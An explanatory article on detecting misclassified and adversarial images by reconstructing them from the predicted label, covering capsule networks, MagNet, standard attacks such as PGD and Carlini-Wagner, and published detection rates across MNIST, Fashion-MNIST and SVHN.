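# Detecting misclassified and adversarial inputs by reconstructing them from the predicted label

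## Background: classifiers, adversarial examples and reconstruction

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "7" or "shirt". To check the label, a second network redraws the picture from the label and a short code for how the object appears. If the redrawn picture differs greatly from the original, the label may be wrong, or somebody may have tampered with the image. Most of the central experiments date from 2018 to 2022. They grew out of the 2013 discovery that tiny, deliberate changes to an image, often too small to see, can make a neural network give almost any label an attacker chooses.

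Classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists them in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning and describes many of the known remedies as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they appear to work, without proof that they do.

### How a classifier arrives at a label

To a neural network an image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a greyscale picture and three for each pixel of a colour one, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Layer after layer transforms the list until one number per class remains. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into positive values that add up to one:

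p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of class i.

The classifier returns the class with the largest value. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) treat each value as the probability that the image belongs to that class, which is the usual interpretation. People commonly call the largest value the classifier's confidence.

The term "confidence" is a little misleading, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. One logit of 6 and nine of 0 give a confidence of about 98%, and so do one logit of −94 and nine of −100. The score measures how far the winning class is ahead of the other classes, but doesn't separately measure whether the image looks like the winning class or like anything in the training data. A digit classifier given a photograph of a tiger must still output a digit, and can do so with high confidence.

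Four datasets of small labelled images recur in the experiments. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels by 28. Fashion-MNIST has the same format and also has ten classes, but its images show clothes, shoes and bags. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour photographs of digits on house fronts. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels by 32, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes.

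Some image datasets are harder to classify than others. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, trained the same type of network on three datasets, and it mislabelled 0.6% of the clean test images in MNIST, 9.6% in Fashion-MNIST and 10.7% in SVHN. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, warn against judging a defence only on MNIST, whose security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10.

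### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They kept a trained network fixed and searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make the network give a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that worked and was hard to see. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich.

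Random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes at fooling a classifier. In a 2013 experiment on MNIST, the classifier still got about half the digits right under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. It got none of the adversarial versions right, though they had less than a tenth of the distortion. The adversarial images often misled other networks too, including some trained on different data, which is called transferability. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same puzzle, that a network can give different labels to two pictures that look identical to people.

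An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x so that the classifier mislabels x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ, which depends on the norm used to measure it. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm is the Euclidean distance between x and x + δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If an attacker moves all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.3, the perturbation has an l-infinity size of 0.3 and an l2 size of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. Qin and colleagues set their l-infinity budget at 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10.

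In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) propose an explanation for why such small changes have such large effects. They start with a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every pixel by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

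The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image x in a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L), where L is the classifier's loss on the correct label and ∇L measures how the loss changes with each pixel. With ε at 0.25, one MNIST network of the time mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Two stronger attacks followed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats small FGSM steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put PGD forward as a benchmark. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Its l2 version minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ falls as the target class overtakes the others and c balances the two terms.

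### What the attacker knows

These attacks use gradients, so they suit a white-box attacker, who knows the network's design and all its weights. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but papers differ on what else the attacker knows or can do. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detectors, the black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knows the network's architecture, trains a substitute network, and attacks the substitute in the hope that the same inputs will fool the original. "Black-box" percentages from different papers can therefore refer to quite different attackers.

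When a classifier is paired with a detector, an attacker may know everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner separate attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of the detector. An attacker with zero knowledge can only use a standard attack, which targets the classifier and ignores the detector, though the attack can still be white-box with respect to the classifier. A detector-aware attack, which much of the literature calls "adaptive", targets both at once. Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to evade all ten of the published detectors they tested. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, later did the same to thirteen newer defences, almost all of which had survived adaptive tests by their own designers.

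### Discriminative and generative classifiers

The classifiers described so far are discriminative. They learn p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, directly. A generative classifier works the other way round: it learns p(x|y), how probable the image is among images of class y, and reaches the label through Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

Here p(y) is how common the class is, and p(x) is how probable the image is overall. Since p(x) is the same for every class, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) p(y). The most probable class is therefore the one that best accounts for the image, after allowing for how common each class is.

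As an invented example, suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and an odd image has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under "cat" and 10⁻¹² under "dog". Bayes' rule gives "cat" a probability of 99.9%. But if ordinary cat pictures have probabilities around 10⁻³ under "cat", this image is very unusual for a cat picture. A generative classifier can detect this because it computes the image's probability under each class, while a discriminative classifier only produces the 99.9%.

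Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built a detector on this difference. It rejects an image when the joint probability of the image and its predicted label, p(x, y), falls well below the usual range for that class. They expect a cat image that an attacker has altered to be classified as a dog to have a low joint probability with the label "dog", unless the image is ambiguous.

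People sometimes use "generative" loosely for any classifier with a reconstruction network attached. The capsule networks that Qin and colleagues use are generative only in this loose sense. A capsule is a group of neurons whose output encodes both whether a class is present and how it appears. The network first classifies the image, then reconstructs it from the features of the predicted class. The reconstruction can give reason to doubt the label, but the network doesn't use it to choose the label.

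### Autoencoders and MagNet

Researchers used reconstruction to test inputs before they tied it to a label. The basic tool is the autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input to its output. An encoder turns the image into an internal code, usually much shorter than the image, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the two images. A short code can't hold enough information to reproduce arbitrary images, so training favours features the training images share. An autoencoder trained only on digits should therefore reconstruct digits well and most other things badly.

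A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and training raises a lower bound on the probability of the training images. The trained model can estimate p(x), or p(x|y) if it is also given the label. Li and colleagues compute their class scores from p(x|y).

Meng and Chen (2017) used a plain autoencoder to defend against adversarial examples in *MagNet*. They reasoned that natural images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values, and that adversarial examples mostly lie off it. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should therefore reconstruct adversarial ones poorly, so MagNet flags any input whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. To handle changes too small for this detector to catch, a second component, the reformer, gives the classifier a reconstruction instead of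 the original image.

MagNet's results looked excellent against an attacker without access to its parameters. Carlini-Wagner l2 attacks cut the bare classifier's accuracy to zero on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. With MagNet, the system either flagged or correctly labelled 99.5% of the attacked images on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 version needed extra detectors, which compared the classifier's output on an image with its output on the reconstruction. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

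Meng and Chen reported that when they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the reformer itself, every adversarial example got past it. To counter this, they trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each use, so that the attacker could not know which one to target. In a CIFAR-10 test of the reformer alone, this brought accuracy back to about 80%.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated MagNet the same year it appeared, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that would fool all of them at once. Their objective added up the distance from the original image, how far the image fell short of getting the target label after passing through each reformer, and how far each detector's score exceeded its threshold. To leave a margin of safety, they made their own detectors stricter than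 MagNet's, rejecting 1% of clean images where MagNet rejected 0.1%.

The images then transferred to a copy of MagNet whose parameters the attack had never used, succeeding 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average l2 distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, so attacking MagNet required somewhat larger changes to the images, but the increase was far too small to make MagNet an effective defense.

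One problem is that an unconditional autoencoder's reconstruction error measures how closely an input resembles the training data in general, regardless of the predicted label. If a few faint changes to a handwritten 4 make the classifier output "9", the image is still a good picture of a digit, and a capable autoencoder may rebuild it faithfully. Qin and colleagues make the related point that if adversarial examples can lie within the distribution of natural images, as some researchers argue, a detector that models only this distribution may miss them.

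Conditioning the reconstruction on the predicted label tests whether the input looks like the predicted class, rather than whether it looks like a normal image. If the classifier labels a 4 as a 9, a decoder that receives only the features for "9" will tend to draw a 9, which differs from the input however natural the 4 looks.

### Measuring a detector

A detector of this kind flags an input when its reconstruction error exceeds a detection threshold. Qin and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on clean validation images, which fixes the false positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, at 5%. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Carlini and Wagner found that one type of detector could catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 only by flagging 40% of clean images. Even with a 5% false positive rate, most of the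 inputs a detector flags will be clean if attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, it will flag about 495 clean images and at most 100 attacks.

Two further rates describe the attacked images. The success rate is the share that receive a wrong label, or in a targeted attack the attacker's chosen label, whether or not the detector flags them. The undetected rate is the share of all attacked images that both get that label and pass the detector. Qin and colleagues report the two side by side, and their targeted white-box attacks on a capsule network for SVHN show why. Out of every 100 attacked images:

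| Attack | Received the target label | Flagged among these | Passed undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| PGD | 84 | 38 | 46 |

The detector worked better against PGD, catching 38 of the 84 successful images, than against FGSM, where it caught only 2 of 22. FGSM still has the lower undetected rate, with 20 images missed against 46 for PGD, almost entirely because the classifier never assigned the target label to 78 of the 100 FGSM images.

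## How the predicted label is tested by reconstruction

The decoder used in this test began as a training aid. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, added it to a digit classifier to help the classifier learn more detailed features. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) kept using the decoder after training and compared its reconstructions with the inputs. Qin and colleagues, including all three, then tried the method on more attacks and more kinds of network.

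### What a capsule's output contains

A capsule outputs a vector, whereas an ordinary neuron outputs one number. The last layer of the 2017 digit network has ten capsules, one per digit, and each outputs 16 numbers, called its pose vector. The vector's length, always between 0 and 1, represents the probability that the digit is present, and its direction describes how the digit looks. The capsule with the longest vector is called the winning capsule, and its class is the predicted label.

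A squashing function keeps the length below 1. If s is the capsule's total input, its output is

v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) · (s / ‖s‖).

The direction stays the same, but an input of length 3 becomes a vector of length 0.9, and an input of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01. The input comes from 1,152 smaller capsules in the layer below. Each one predicts the pose of every digit from the part of the image it covers, and a procedure called routing gives more weight to the predictions that agree. A digit capsule therefore produces a long vector when predictions from many parts of the image agree on that digit's pose.

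To find out what the 16 numbers mean, Sabour and colleagues changed them one at a time and looked at how the decoder's output changed. One number almost always controlled the width of the digit. Others controlled stroke thickness, slant, or local details such as the length of a 2's tail. So the vector of the "9" capsule is a compact description of one particular 9.

### Training the decoder

The classifier and the decoder train together. The classifier's part of the loss is a margin loss, which adds up one term for each class k:

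L_k = T_k · max(0, 0.9 − ‖v_k‖)² + 0.5 · (1 − T_k) · max(0, ‖v_k‖ − 0.1)².

T_k is 1 if the image shows class k and 0 otherwise. The correct capsule adds to the loss only if its vector is shorter than 0.9, and a wrong capsule adds to it only if its vector is longer than 0.1. If the correct vector has length 0.8 and one wrong vector has length 0.3, the loss is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03.

The decoder's part of the loss is the sum of squared pixel differences between the image and the reconstruction, multiplied by 0.0005. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit are off by 0.1, the sum is 7.84 and adds about 0.004 to the loss. Sabour and colleagues chose such a small factor so that classification would dominate. The reconstruction term still lowered the classifier's error on MNIST from 0.35% to 0.25%.

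The decoder is a fully connected network with hidden layers of 512 and 1,024 units and one output unit for each pixel value. Its input is the ten pose vectors joined end to end, 160 numbers in total, after the masking step has set nine of the vectors to zero. The position of the remaining vector indicates the class, and its 16 values describe the pose. In effect, each class has its own weights into the first hidden layer, and all ten classes share the rest of the network.

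In training, the surviving vector belongs to the true class. When the network is in use, the true class is unknown, so the vector of the predicted class survives instead. Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, made the same switch in their own version of the detector. The decoder has been trained to redraw 4s from the "4" capsule, but not from the "9" capsule. *MixDefense* (2021), which describes a later detector of this type, attributes the poor reconstruction of images given the wrong label to this lack of training.

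That reason is only partly convincing. Nothing in the training loss makes reconstructions from the wrong capsules bad, so their quality has to be tested by experiment. On clean MNIST images, they are bad. Qin and colleagues found that the distances for the correct capsule and for the other capsules form two clearly different distributions. When Frosst and colleagues decoded digits from every capsule in turn, usually only the correct one produced a sensible picture.

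### The procedure

With a trained network, the test of an image x has five steps:

1. The network classifies x. Call the predicted class f(x).
2. The masking step keeps the winning capsule's pose vector, v_f(x), and sets the other pose vectors to zero.
3. The decoder turns the result into an image, r(v_f(x)).
4. The detector computes the reconstruction error, d(x) = ‖r(v_f(x)) − x‖, as a Euclidean distance over all pixels.
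5. It flags x if d(x) is greater than a threshold θ.

θ is the 95th percentile of the clean validation errors, so the detector isn't fitted to any particular attack. Frosst and colleagues note that a real system should set θ according to how likely an attack is. All classes share one threshold, so a class whose clean images are harder to reconstruct will account for more than its share of the false alarms.

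The test takes little extra computation because it runs the decoder only once after the usual classification. In the 2017 network, the decoder has about 1.4 million of the 8.2 million parameters.

Frosst and colleagues illustrate the test with a 6 and a 9 that they altered with FGSM, the one-step attack, so that the network labelled both "1". To a person they still looked like a 6 and a 9. The decoder reconstructed them from the "1" capsule, and the resulting images looked more like a 1 than the inputs did, so the distance between each input and its reconstruction was large.

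### A four-pixel example

The arithmetic is easier to follow on an invented example with four-pixel images and two classes. Images of class A have the form (s, s, 0, 0), with the left pair of pixels lit, and images of class B have the form (0, 0, s, s), with the right pair lit. The brightness s can vary and plays the role of the pose vector. For a given label, the decoder uses whichever s brings its reconstruction closest to the input.

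The input (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) is a slightly noisy A. Under label A, the best s is 0.9 and the drawing is (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0). It differs from the input by 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so the error is √0.02 ≈ 0.14. Under label B, the best drawing is (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1), which misses both bright pixels, so the error is √1.62 ≈ 1.27.

An attacker now changes every pixel by 0.1, and the image becomes (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2). It still looks like an A, but suppose the classifier is faulty and outputs B.

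| Image | Error under A | Error under B |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| Altered (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | 1.13 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the detector flags the altered image because the image's reconstruction error under the predicted label is 1.13. If the classifier had correctly output A, the error would have been 0.28 and the image would have passed.

The attack changed the label but only slightly changed the error under B. Its four changes of 0.1 moved the image a distance of √0.04 = 0.2, so the image's distance from the nearest drawing of a B can't have fallen by more than 0.2. Even when a tiny change flips a classifier's output, it can't alter the image's distance from a fixed set of drawings by more than the size of the change.

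Unlike in the example, a real capsule network uses the pose vector from its classifier instead of searching for the best pose. The attack has also disturbed that vector, so the error can be larger than the smallest one the decoder could achieve for that label.

### The same test in an ordinary network

Capsules suit this test because they already keep a separate description for each class. Frosst and colleagues, and later Qin and colleagues, gave an ordinary convolutional neural network (CNN) the same property by dividing its last hidden layer into groups of neurons, one for each class. The sum of a group's outputs is the logit of its class. If the "9" group outputs 2, 0, 3 and 1, the logit for "9" is 6. The group also takes the place of the pose vector. The network picks the class with the largest sum, sets all the other groups to zero and passes the result to the decoder. Qin and colleagues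 call this model CNN+CR, for "conditional reconstruction".

Only the sum of each group is fixed, so its individual values can still vary to describe the object's appearance. Deng and colleagues instead gave each class a vector of 16 numbers inside a modified AlexNet, an older, well-known CNN, and calculated each logit as a weighted sum of the numbers in that class's vector.

A third model, CNN+R, leaves out the masking, so its decoder receives the whole last hidden layer. It is otherwise identical to CNN+CR, including the number of parameters. Comparing the two therefore tests whether tying the reconstruction to the predicted label improves the detection of attacks.

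The comparison is useful but doesn't fully isolate the effect of the label, for two reasons. First, masking leaves the decoder with only a tenth of the values, so an advantage for CNN+CR could come partly from the shorter code. Second, CNN+R's decoder also receives information about the label, because the logits are sums over the layer it reads. An attack that raises the "9" logit must therefore also change the decoder's input. This makes CNN+R a stricter control than a separate autoencoder such as MagNet's.

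### Two further checks

The threshold test uses only the reconstruction error under the predicted label. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) adds two checks that use other information from the network.

The local best detector decodes the image from every class capsule and flags it if some other class gives a smaller error than the predicted one:

argmin_j ‖r(v_j) − x‖ ≠ f(x).

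In the four-pixel example, the altered image has an error of 0.28 under A and 1.13 under B. The classifier predicted B, so this check flags the image whatever the threshold. The check requires running the decoder once for every class.

The cycle-consistency detector feeds the reconstruction back into the classifier and flags the image if the label changes:

f(r(v_f(x))) ≠ f(x).

Qin and colleagues show an image of a 4 that a PGD attack altered so that the network labelled it "3". When they fed the reconstruction from the "3" capsule back into the network, the network labelled it "4".

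Part of the reason the "3" capsule yields a picture of a 4 is probably that this network has extra capsules for the background. Masking never removes them, and all the reconstructions share them. The SVHN version has 25 capsules with four numbers each, ten for the digits and 15 for the background, so the decoder receives 60 background numbers and only four from the winning digit. Much of the original image could reach the decoder through the background capsules, whatever the predicted label is.

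The four-pixel example shows when the cycle check helps. Suppose the decoder largely ignores the label B and draws a cleaned-up version of the input, (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1). This drawing is only 0.2 from the altered image, so the image passes the threshold test. But the classifier labels the drawing A, and the cycle check flags the mismatch. The original decoder instead draws a clear B, (0, 0, 0.2, 0.2). If the classifier labels that drawing B, the cycle check finds no mismatch, but the reconstruction error of 1.13 reveals the attack. Neither check works if the decoder copies the altered image exactly, because the error is then zero and the classifier gives the copy the same wrong label.

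Qin and colleagues flag an image if any of the three checks flags it, so false alarms accumulate. The local best and cycle checks have no adjustable threshold, so their false alarm rates depend entirely on how the network was trained. The effect was large for the cycle check, which flagged 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 test images in a capsule network with ordinary training. Reconstructions of photographs are blurry, and the classifier often labeled them differently from the originals. Changing θ, the threshold for the remaining check, could not have brought the combined rate below 33.46%.

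They dealt with this by adding a cycle-consistency loss to the training:

ℓ_cyc = ℓ_net(f(r(v_f(x))), f(x)).

Here ℓ_net is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network, given the reconstruction, assigns to the class it predicted for the original image. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. This term again has a weight of 0.0005 in the total loss. With this term included in training, all three checks could run together on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%, and the network classified 92.6% of clean images correctly.

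### Conditions for the test to work

In the four-pixel example, the decoder for B can light only the right-hand pixels, and the test depends on this limit. If the decoder had a second free number, so that it drew (t, t, s, s), it could reproduce the altered A with zero error even though the label was B. A real decoder has no such built-in limits, because all the classes share most of its layers, so it has to learn them in training.

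Experiments on plain autoencoders give some reason to doubt this. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with a code of only two numbers, then searched the possible codes for pictures it would reconstruct well. They found a shape that resembled none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training digit. An autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s reconstructed a blend of the two almost as well.

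Bouman and Heskes also prove that a linear autoencoder can reconstruct points perfectly at any distance from its training data. The four-pixel decoders have the same weakness. They reproduce an entirely black image without error under both labels when s is zero, even if every training image was bright. In the MNIST experiments, whether the problem appeared depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, so a network that looks sound in one test may still be flawed. These autoencoders didn't use labels, and a class-conditional decoder has less freedom. But the result shows that a short code doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar images will reconstruct badly.

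The code must also not carry a hidden copy of the image. Suppose the code for B is a single number with several decimal places, and the image is (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2). The encoder could output 0.2008, and the decoder could read the first part as the brightness of the right pair and the final 08 as the brightness of the left pair. The code is still one number and the label is still B, but the decoder can redraw the A.

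Something like this has happened in practice. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a pair of networks, one that turned aerial photographs into maps and one that turned the maps back into photographs. Training reduced the difference between each photograph and its reconstruction. In one case the second network perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a roof, although the map showed plain grey there. The first network had learned to store such details in the map as a faint pattern that people couldn't see, and the second had learned to decode it. Changing the map by about 1% of the brightness range was enough to spoil the reconstructed photograph.

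A map can hide far more detail than 16 numbers can, so the danger is smaller for the MNIST capsule network than for decoders with long codes or many background capsules. The finding by Chu and colleagues is also relevant to the cycle-consistency loss, which requires the classifier to give the reconstruction the right label but doesn't require the reconstruction to look right to a person. Two networks trained together could in principle satisfy this loss by using a faint pattern that the classifier recognizes.

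Finally, the distance has to be large when the class is wrong and small when it is right. Euclidean distance does this in the example because A and B light different pixels, but it fails if we add a class C whose images have the form (s, s, 0.2, 0.2). The image (0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2) fits class C exactly, but if the classifier labels it A, the error is only 0.28, which is below the threshold, so the detector accepts the wrong label. The detector also wrongly flags an A on a grey background, (0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3), because its error under the correct label is 0.42.

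Frosst and colleagues acknowledged this dependence and observed that, on their three datasets, pixel distance roughly follows similarity of meaning. Later designs often change the measure. *MixDefense* replaces pixel distance with a distance learned by another network. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses neither pixels nor labels. Small networks trained on clean data reconstruct the classifier's hidden layers from its final one, and a large squared error counts as a sign of attack. This too works only if the small networks cannot reproduce the attack's changes.

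## Detection rates against standard attacks and corrupted images

Frosst and colleagues ran the first tests of the method in 2018. They trained a capsule network, CNN+CR and CNN+R on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and set the false positive rate to 5% for each. They ran a black-box test with FGSM images made using a separate, ordinary CNN, and a white-box test with the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD. All three networks detected some BIM attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only the capsule network detected any on SVHN.

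In the black-box test, the detectors also flagged altered images that the classifier still labeled correctly, so they must have been reacting to the alteration itself as well as to wrong labels.

### Results on three datasets

Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with stronger attacks. PGD moved each pixel by up to 0.01 per step, for 1,000 steps on MNIST, 500 on Fashion-MNIST and 200 on SVHN. For targeted attacks, they picked the target at random from the nine wrong classes. All of these attacks are white-box, but they are not designed to evade the detector. Each cell below gives the success rate and then the undetected rate, as percentages of all attacked images.

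| Attack | Capsule network | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | |
| PGD, targeted | 86 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| PGD, untargeted | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 99 / 2 | 89 / 8 | 100 / 47 |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 100 / 19 | 100 / 28 | 100 / 63 |
| **Fashion-MNIST** | | | |
| PGD, targeted | 55 / 10 | 89 / 28 | 98 / 19 |
| PGD, untargeted | 87 / 51 | 100 / 24 | 100 / 34 |
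| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 100 / 26 | 87 / 37 | 99 / 81 |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 100 / 68 | 100 / 72 | 100 / 87 |
| **SVHN** | | | |
| PGD, targeted | 84 / 46 | 99 / 90 | 100 / 86 |
| PGD, untargeted | 99 / 68 | 100 / 89 | 100 / 92 |
| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 100 / 90 | 99 / 93 | 100 / 94 |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 100 / 94 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 95 |

On MNIST, all three detectors caught every successful PGD, FGSM and BIM attack. Only Carlini-Wagner attacks evaded detection. On Fashion-MNIST, even the capsule network missed about half of the untargeted PGD attacks.

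On SVHN, the three detectors missed between 90% and 95% of untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, which is hardly better than chance. A detector that flagged 5% of all images at random would miss 95% of attacks that always succeed.

The capsule network detected targeted attacks more often than untargeted ones. Of every 100 PGD attacks on Fashion-MNIST, 55 targeted attacks succeeded and 10 of those went undetected, compared with 87 and 51 for untargeted attacks. This is probably because an untargeted attack can use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, which is often one that resembles the image. Fashion-MNIST has several similar classes, including shirts, T-shirts, pullovers and coats, so a reconstruction of a pullover can be close in pixel distance to an image of a shirt.

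### Why Carlini-Wagner attacks are harder to catch than PGD

The two attacks make changes of very different sizes. PGD does not favor changes smaller than its budget allows, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works. Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) measured the average l2 size of targeted Carlini-Wagner changes on capsule networks in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. The last column below gives the largest l2 size that Qin and colleagues' budgets allow for PGD.

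| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner, average | PGD, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| SVHN | 0.60 | 5.5 |

In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) measured both attacks on the same SVHN capsule network and found an even wider gap, with average perturbation sizes of 1.65 for PGD and 0.02 for Carlini-Wagner.

A large change to an image raises the reconstruction error even if the reconstruction stays the same, because the decoder has learned to produce digits or clothes and can't reproduce a pattern of small pixel changes. Suppose an image is a distance of 4 from the reconstruction for its new label, and the threshold is 5. If an attack adds a change of size 6 that is orthogonal to the existing difference, the error becomes √(4² + 6²) ≈ 7.2, and the detector flags the image. With a change of size 1.8, the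 error is only √(4² + 1.8²) ≈ 4.4, and the image passes.

The perfect MNIST scores against PGD are partly a result of the large perturbation budget of 0.3. They show that the detector can catch heavy tampering, which is useful, but they are weak evidence that it can detect a wrong label. Carlini-Wagner attacks test this better because their perturbations add so little to the reconstruction error by themselves.

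*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses the same effect to defeat a different kind of detector. Some tools for spotting AI-generated images treat a low reconstruction error as a sign that an image came from a generator. The attack raises that error with imperceptible changes to the image.

### What conditioning on the label adds

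Neither CNN+CR nor CNN+R, the version without masking, missed any PGD attacks on MNIST, so those results can't show which detects them better. Against Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST, conditioning cut the undetected rate from 63% to 28% for untargeted attacks and from 47% to 8% for targeted ones. On Fashion-MNIST, it cut the targeted rate from 81% to 37%, but the untargeted rate only from 87% to 72%.

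The results for PGD are mixed. On Fashion-MNIST, CNN+CR missed fewer untargeted attacks than CNN+R (24% against 34%) but more targeted ones (28% against 19%). On SVHN, the two were within five percentage points of each other on every attack. This pattern makes sense if conditioning on the label helps most when an attack leaves few other traces, since both detectors can react to a large change. Some of CNN+CR's advantage may also come from its shorter code.

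The capsule network, which also conditions on the label, usually had the lowest undetected rate of the three, but this rate also depends on how often the attack fools the classifier. In targeted PGD attacks on Fashion-MNIST, the capsule network's detector flagged 82% of successful images (45 of 55), and CNN+R's flagged 81% (79 of 98). The capsule network's undetected rate was lower, 10% against 19%, almost entirely because its classifier was harder to fool. Against untargeted PGD on the same dataset, the capsule network missed about twice as many attacks as CNN+CR.

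Capsule classifiers may also be no harder to fool than ordinary CNNs. Michels and colleagues found that Carlini-Wagner attacks needed larger changes on capsule networks than on CNNs for MNIST, but slightly smaller ones for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Gu and colleagues suspect that routing, the procedure that weighs the smaller capsules' predictions, obscures the gradients that attacks rely on. Their Vote-Attack skips routing and computes gradients from the average of those predictions. Combining it with FGSM on Fashion-MNIST raised the success rate from 40% to 75% and the undetected rate from 29% to 46%, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

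The SVHN results are the best evidence for the capsule detector itself. It flagged 38 of the 84 successful targeted PGD attacks, while CNN+CR flagged 9 of 99.

### A replication with different results

Gu and colleagues also rebuilt all three detectors, with the same type of capsule network and the same rule for setting the threshold. They used untargeted attacks, so the right comparison is with the untargeted figures from 2020. For PGD, the success and undetected rates were:

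| Network and dataset | Qin and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule network, Fashion-MNIST | 87 / 51 | 91 / 51 |
| CNN+CR, Fashion-MNIST | 100 / 24 | 98 / 68 |
| CNN+R, Fashion-MNIST | 100 / 34 | 100 / 76 |
| Capsule network, MNIST | 99 / 0 | 78 / 33 |
| Capsule network, SVHN | 99 / 68 | 100 / 92 |

On Fashion-MNIST, more than half of the attacks on the capsule network went undetected, which almost exactly matches the original result. It seems to contradict the original only if compared with the original's 10% figure, which is for targeted attacks. The other four rows differ from the original, and all show weaker detection.

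One possible cause is that the attacks in the replication made smaller changes, which could make them harder to detect. Their lower success rate on MNIST suggests that they were weaker. Gu and colleagues don't give the budget or the number of steps for this experiment. Elsewhere in the paper, they use a budget of 0.047 on SVHN, less than half of the original 0.1, which would limit the l2 size of the changes to 2.6 instead of 5.5.

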